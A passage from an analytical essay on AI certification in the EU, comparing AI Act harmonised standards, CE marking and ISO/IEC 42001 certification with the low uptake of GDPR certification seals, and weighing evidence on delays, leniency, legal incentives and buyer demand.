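In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems and came out in summer 2026 (Dr. Datenschutz, *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*). The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*).

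The first standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation, nearly as long as the wait for the first approved GDPR scheme. In October 2026 the rest were still in development. The maker of the hiring tool can now follow a harmonised standard when it writes its internal procedures, but no harmonised standard covers the accuracy of its rankings or the quality of its data.

Lawmakers responded to the delay by postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. The amended Article 113, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, postpones those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. One aim, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*,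 was to give companies the standards and guidelines before they must comply.

Postponing a deadline does not produce the missing standards. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. The organisations that missed two deadlines now have about a year before the Annex III duties begin. If they miss again, lawmakers can postpone again, or providers can prove compliance without a full set of standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent. That may well improve the standards, but it seems unlikely to speed them up.

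A mandatory mark can also appear on few products because few count as high-risk. As Autischer and colleagues explain, a system used in one of the Annex III areas can escape the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does not significantly influence human decisions, provided that it does not profile people. A tool that converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify for this exemption, while one that ranks job applicants would struggle to. Providers have an incentive to describe their products in ways that fit the exemption, so a low number of CE marks could partly reflect self-serving classification.

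### A popular seal can be a weak check

Edwards and Veale also worried that the owners of private seals are too lenient with their members, which would be a problem even if AI certificates sold well. The owners depend on members' fees. If an owner punishes a member too harshly, the member may leave, perhaps for a less demanding seal, and the owner loses income. This leniency gradually makes the seal worth less as a guarantee.

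Edwards and Veale give the example of TRUSTe, one of the largest American privacy seals. From 2000 to 2015 the EU let US companies receive Europeans' personal data under an agreement called Safe Harbor, even though US law did not protect the data adequately by EU standards. Companies could join a seal such as TRUSTe to show that they met the agreement's privacy standards. Yet by 2000, according to research that Edwards and Veale cite, TRUSTe already had a long history of overlooking major breaches by its members or imposing only weak sanctions.

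The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015. Edwards and Veale blame both TRUSTe's weak seal and the US surveillance that Edward Snowden had exposed. The surveillance probably mattered more, since it prompted the complaint behind the case. TRUSTe's leniency would be troubling even without the ruling, because companies were using its seal the whole time.

A company seeking an AI certificate pays the body that assesses it. Accreditation limits that body's temptation to be lenient, and under the GDPR a data protection authority can also block a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has accreditation but no regulator with that power. Lawmakers could add one, but they would risk repeating the approval delays that held up GDPR certification.

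## The case that AI certification will be used more, and what divides the two sides

GDPR certification is voluntary, but once the AI Act's rules apply, the maker of a high-risk AI system will need a CE marking to sell it in the EU. This is the simplest reason to expect AI marks to be used more than GDPR seals. Optimists can add that the AI Act rewards companies for following its standards, and that corporate customers may insist on a certificate even where no law requires one.

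Two papers develop the point about customers. Cihon and colleagues (2021) argue that certification lets outsiders learn what a company already knows about its own AI. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that independent certification could make trustworthy AI profitable. Neither paper mentions GDPR certification, so neither directly addresses the sceptics' case. Their examples from outside AI include environmental management, green buildings and data security, where certificates came into wide use. GDPR certification, the EU's own attempt to certify how companies handle data, would have been a closer but less encouraging comparison.

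### Compulsion

Low uptake of a voluntary seal may mean companies considered it and decided it was not worth the money. The maker of the hiring tool has no such choice unless it can argue that its product is not high-risk. The number of marks will therefore depend on how many high-risk systems companies sell and how well authorities enforce the law, and hardly at all on whether companies like the mark. Cihon and colleagues, citing an OECD report, note that mandatory certification programmes show higher compliance than voluntary ones, although voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

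This seems right, and a sceptic can accept all of it, because it doesn't apply to voluntary certificates. It also concerns only how many products carry the mark. Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals and rated several kinds of AI certification. They considered self-certification of AI systems highly feasible but poor at ensuring that a certified system meets the criteria, since the company has a conflict of interest. They rated third-party certification of organisations as more accurate but less feasible. These ratings are their own judgements, but the conflict of interest is clear.

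Cihon and colleagues read the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI as calling for compulsory third-party assessment of high-risk systems. The AI Act kept assessment compulsory but doesn't require a third party for most Annex III uses. The CE marking could therefore become common while giving buyers little information.

### Legal reward

A company worried about regulators gains much more from the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard than from anything in Article 42.

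But a company gets the presumption of conformity by following the standard, which it can do without a certificate. The hiring tool's maker can buy a copy of EN 18286, rewrite its quality procedures to match, and sign its own declaration. The presumption is therefore a good reason to expect companies to use the standards, but it gives little reason to expect them to hire certifiers. It also makes compliance easier for companies that need the CE marking anyway.

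Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it is an international standard, not a harmonised one. The European standards organisations are adapting some ISO and IEC texts, so a certified company will have done much of the work needed for the AI Act without getting that presumption.

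Its certificate also covers the organisation, not the product. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard has 38 controls under nine objectives and requires the organisation to assess its risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, the impact on them. The maker of the hiring tool could have a sound procedure for finding bias, pass the audit, and still sell a tool with a bias that the procedure missed. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, says the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

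Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards, the ISO one for customers around the world and the European one for the presumption of conformity. Large companies can afford to do both, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. The sceptics are therefore right that voluntary certificates bring little legal reward, while the reward that the optimists correctly point to belongs to a mark that hardly needs it to be adopted.

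### Speed of approval

ISO/IEC 42001 needed no regulator's approval, and certificates followed fairly quickly. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate eleven months after the standard came out. Under the GDPR, the first certification body was accredited more than four years after the law began to apply.

The comparison makes ISO look somewhat faster than it was, because it starts the clock when the standard was finished. Cihon and colleagues mentioned ISO's early work on an AI management standard in May 2021, so the standard took at least two and a half years. Luxembourg was faster when measured from finished criteria, since its regulator accredited a certification body five months after adopting the GDPR-CARPA criteria. Agreeing on the criteria was the slow part in both cases, and the AI Act's harmonised standards are late for much the same reason.

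Certifiers also started work before anyone had written AI-specific rules for them. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what an auditor of AI management systems must know and do. Before then, accreditors already had a general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and AWS's certificate was accredited, so Tesseract Academy overstates the problem when it calls the gap "nineteen months of certificates with no scheme behind them". But ISO justified the new standard by saying that auditors of AI need specialised knowledge, which suggests that some of the early audits may have been weaker.

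Accreditation can delay voluntary AI certification too. Britain's accreditation service approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier about two years after the standard came out. By September 2026 the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four, as Lagonsin reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026). But a shortage of certifiers in one country limits AI certification less than it limited GDPR certification, because accreditors recognise each other's work internationally and a company can hire a certifier from abroad.

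### Whether buyers will ask for certificates

In theory, customers should want certificates because the maker of an AI system knows far more about it than the buyer does. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover the first kind only by observing many cases. For example, one rejected job applicant cannot tell whether a hiring tool is biased, but somebody with thousands of results can. The second kind, such as whether the maker tested the tool properly before selling it, stays hidden however many cases outsiders observe. A certifier can collect the results, inspect the company and tell everyone else what it finds.

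Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place and that companies with those practices performed better. Companies that were already careful may have been more likely to apply, so certification may not have caused the difference. The studies also concern what certified companies do, not whether they sold more.

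Their paper describes a very discouraging case in Malta, which launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems, run by a dedicated regulator, in summer 2020. Demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers was supposed to attract applicants, but by May 2021 nobody had applied. The programme was less than a year old, and its requirements were heavy. Most applicants would have had to add software to control specified failures and a logging device kept physically in Malta. Still, the programme was open and had no applicants, and GDPR certification gives us the least evidence about that situation.

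Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain weak demand with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one with the same advertising, they discount every seller's claims. A careful company then cannot charge more for its care, so it has less reason to be careful. Publishing more information does not solve the problem, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors evidence to use against it, while a rival that stays silent avoids that risk. A certificate from an independent assessor could let the careful company prove its claim.

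Their evidence includes a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% said they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This fits the idea that investors lack information. But the sample is small, and investors' stated beliefs are weak evidence of whether a certificate would change where they invest.

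Their best example is SOC 2, an audit of how securely a service company handles its customers' data. No law required it, but large corporate buyers began to demand it, which made it effectively compulsory for companies that wanted their business. The payroll host from the GDPR example sells to this kind of buyer. If SOC 2 could spread this way, an AI certificate might too, even without a legal reward. However, Papakonstantinou and colleagues give no figures for SOC 2's growth, and one success doesn't show how often voluntary schemes spread.

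They also scored ten existing AI instruments. ISO/IEC 42001 got "Strong" for assurance but "None" for market signalling, meaning it gives buyers nothing they can readily use. The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme with a mark for consumers, got "Strong" for both. The "None" seems inconsistent with the SOC 2 example, since SOC 2 is not a consumer label either. By contrast, CEPA's Bologa calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's first global trust mark. Companies also advertise the certificate as if buyers cared about it, so "None" looks too low.

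Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that perhaps the most practical objection to their proposal is that buyers may not care about certification, and they concede that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. They reply that certification has to become part of how organisations make decisions, through procurement rules, investors' checks, risk management, insurance pricing and regulation. They point to Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

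This argument depends on purchasers and insurers requiring certificates, and sceptics doubt that they will. The GDPR tried part of this approach, since Article 28 gives certificates a role when companies choose a processor. This did not lead to many certificates, although none were available for the first four years.

*Self-Regulation under the EU AI Act* concludes that AI labels can help small companies win customers' trust, enter markets more easily and reduce legal risk. This conclusion also lacks evidence from buyers, because it is based on an analysis of the labels, which cannot show that any customer chose differently because of one. A better test would be to offer similar buyers the same product with and without a certificate and compare what they chose.

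### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Without such a test, the next best evidence is what sellers pay for. Companies have been buying ISO/IEC 42001 certification since 2024, even though it brings them no legal benefit. A certificate typically lasts three years and requires an annual audit, so it takes about as much commitment as a GDPR certificate.

The holders include some of the largest companies in AI. CEPA's Bologa names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. But a certificate may cover only part of a company's AI. The one AWS announced covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, so a customer of another AWS service would learn little from it.

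The number of holders is much less clear. The best count should be the ISO Survey, which first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. The survey counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from Global ACI, an international accreditation association. The total for ISO/IEC 42001 has had little publicity, and the figures in circulation come from companies that hold the certificate.

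| Source | Claim | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| BCG (2026), a consulting firm, in January | It was among the first 100 organisations certified | Not stated |
| LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, in October | Fewer than 400 organisations hold the certificate | Not stated |

Both companies were promoting their own certification, so they had a reason to make it sound rare. BCG's claim also gives only its place in the order of certification, not the total. The true number could easily be higher than 400. It is probably still far smaller than the number for the much older ISO/IEC 27001, which had 96,709 valid certificates in the 2024 survey, according to Global STD (2025).

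Outsiders would find it hard to count the certificates themselves. Accreditors run a public database, but Tesseract Academy reports that users cannot list the certificates a given certifier has issued. Europrivacy's registry has a similar limitation.

In a survey by BSI, a British certifier, 26% of respondents reported taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells certification to the standard, and a company can align with it for years without paying an auditor. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, fairly describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

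Even so, the list of holders counts against a strong form of the sceptics' argument, because it shows that some companies will pay for annual audits that the law does not reward. Their motives may be mixed. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told Bologa that standards gave the company structure for managing risk, privacy and security. A company that wants that structure may find a certificate worthwhile even if few customers ask for one. But large AI companies can afford certificates that smaller ones cannot, so smaller companies may not follow their example.

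Europrivacy's owner, ECCP, is betting on demand for AI certification. For the AI Act's second anniversary in August 2026, Europrivacy promoted ECCP's AIA Cert as a way to find gaps in compliance, improve governance and provide evidence of both, and suggested combining it with a Europrivacy certificate. These are a vendor's claims, and the promotion includes no customer figures. The launch shows that an organisation with years of experience in GDPR certification thinks AI certificates are worth selling, although offering a certificate costs far less than finding buyers for it.

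### Whether GDPR certification failed or started late

The sceptics' analogy holds only if GDPR certification failed for reasons that also apply to AI. If it merely started late, its low uptake mostly shows that slow regulators can delay adoption.

The recent run of approvals supports the view that uptake of GDPR certification is low because it started late, but that cannot be the full explanation. Europrivacy has been approved since October 2022, and its owner has still not published the total number of certificates issued. ISO/IEC 42001 is newer, and several of the world's best-known technology companies are already certified under it.

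Renewals would be a good test of whether slow approval was the main reason for low uptake. Any GDPR certificate obtained in 2023 will run out by the end of 2026, and holders now know what it cost and whether customers or regulators noticed it. If most renew, certification was probably worth having but arrived too late for many companies to find out. If most let their certificates lapse, slow approval was not the main problem.

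The new certificates for data importers offer another test of whether the late start explains low uptake. If organisations outside the EEA were waiting for these certificates, applications should rise noticeably over the next two or three years. If few importers apply even though the scheme is open to them and has a clear legal use, the late start will be a much less convincing explanation.
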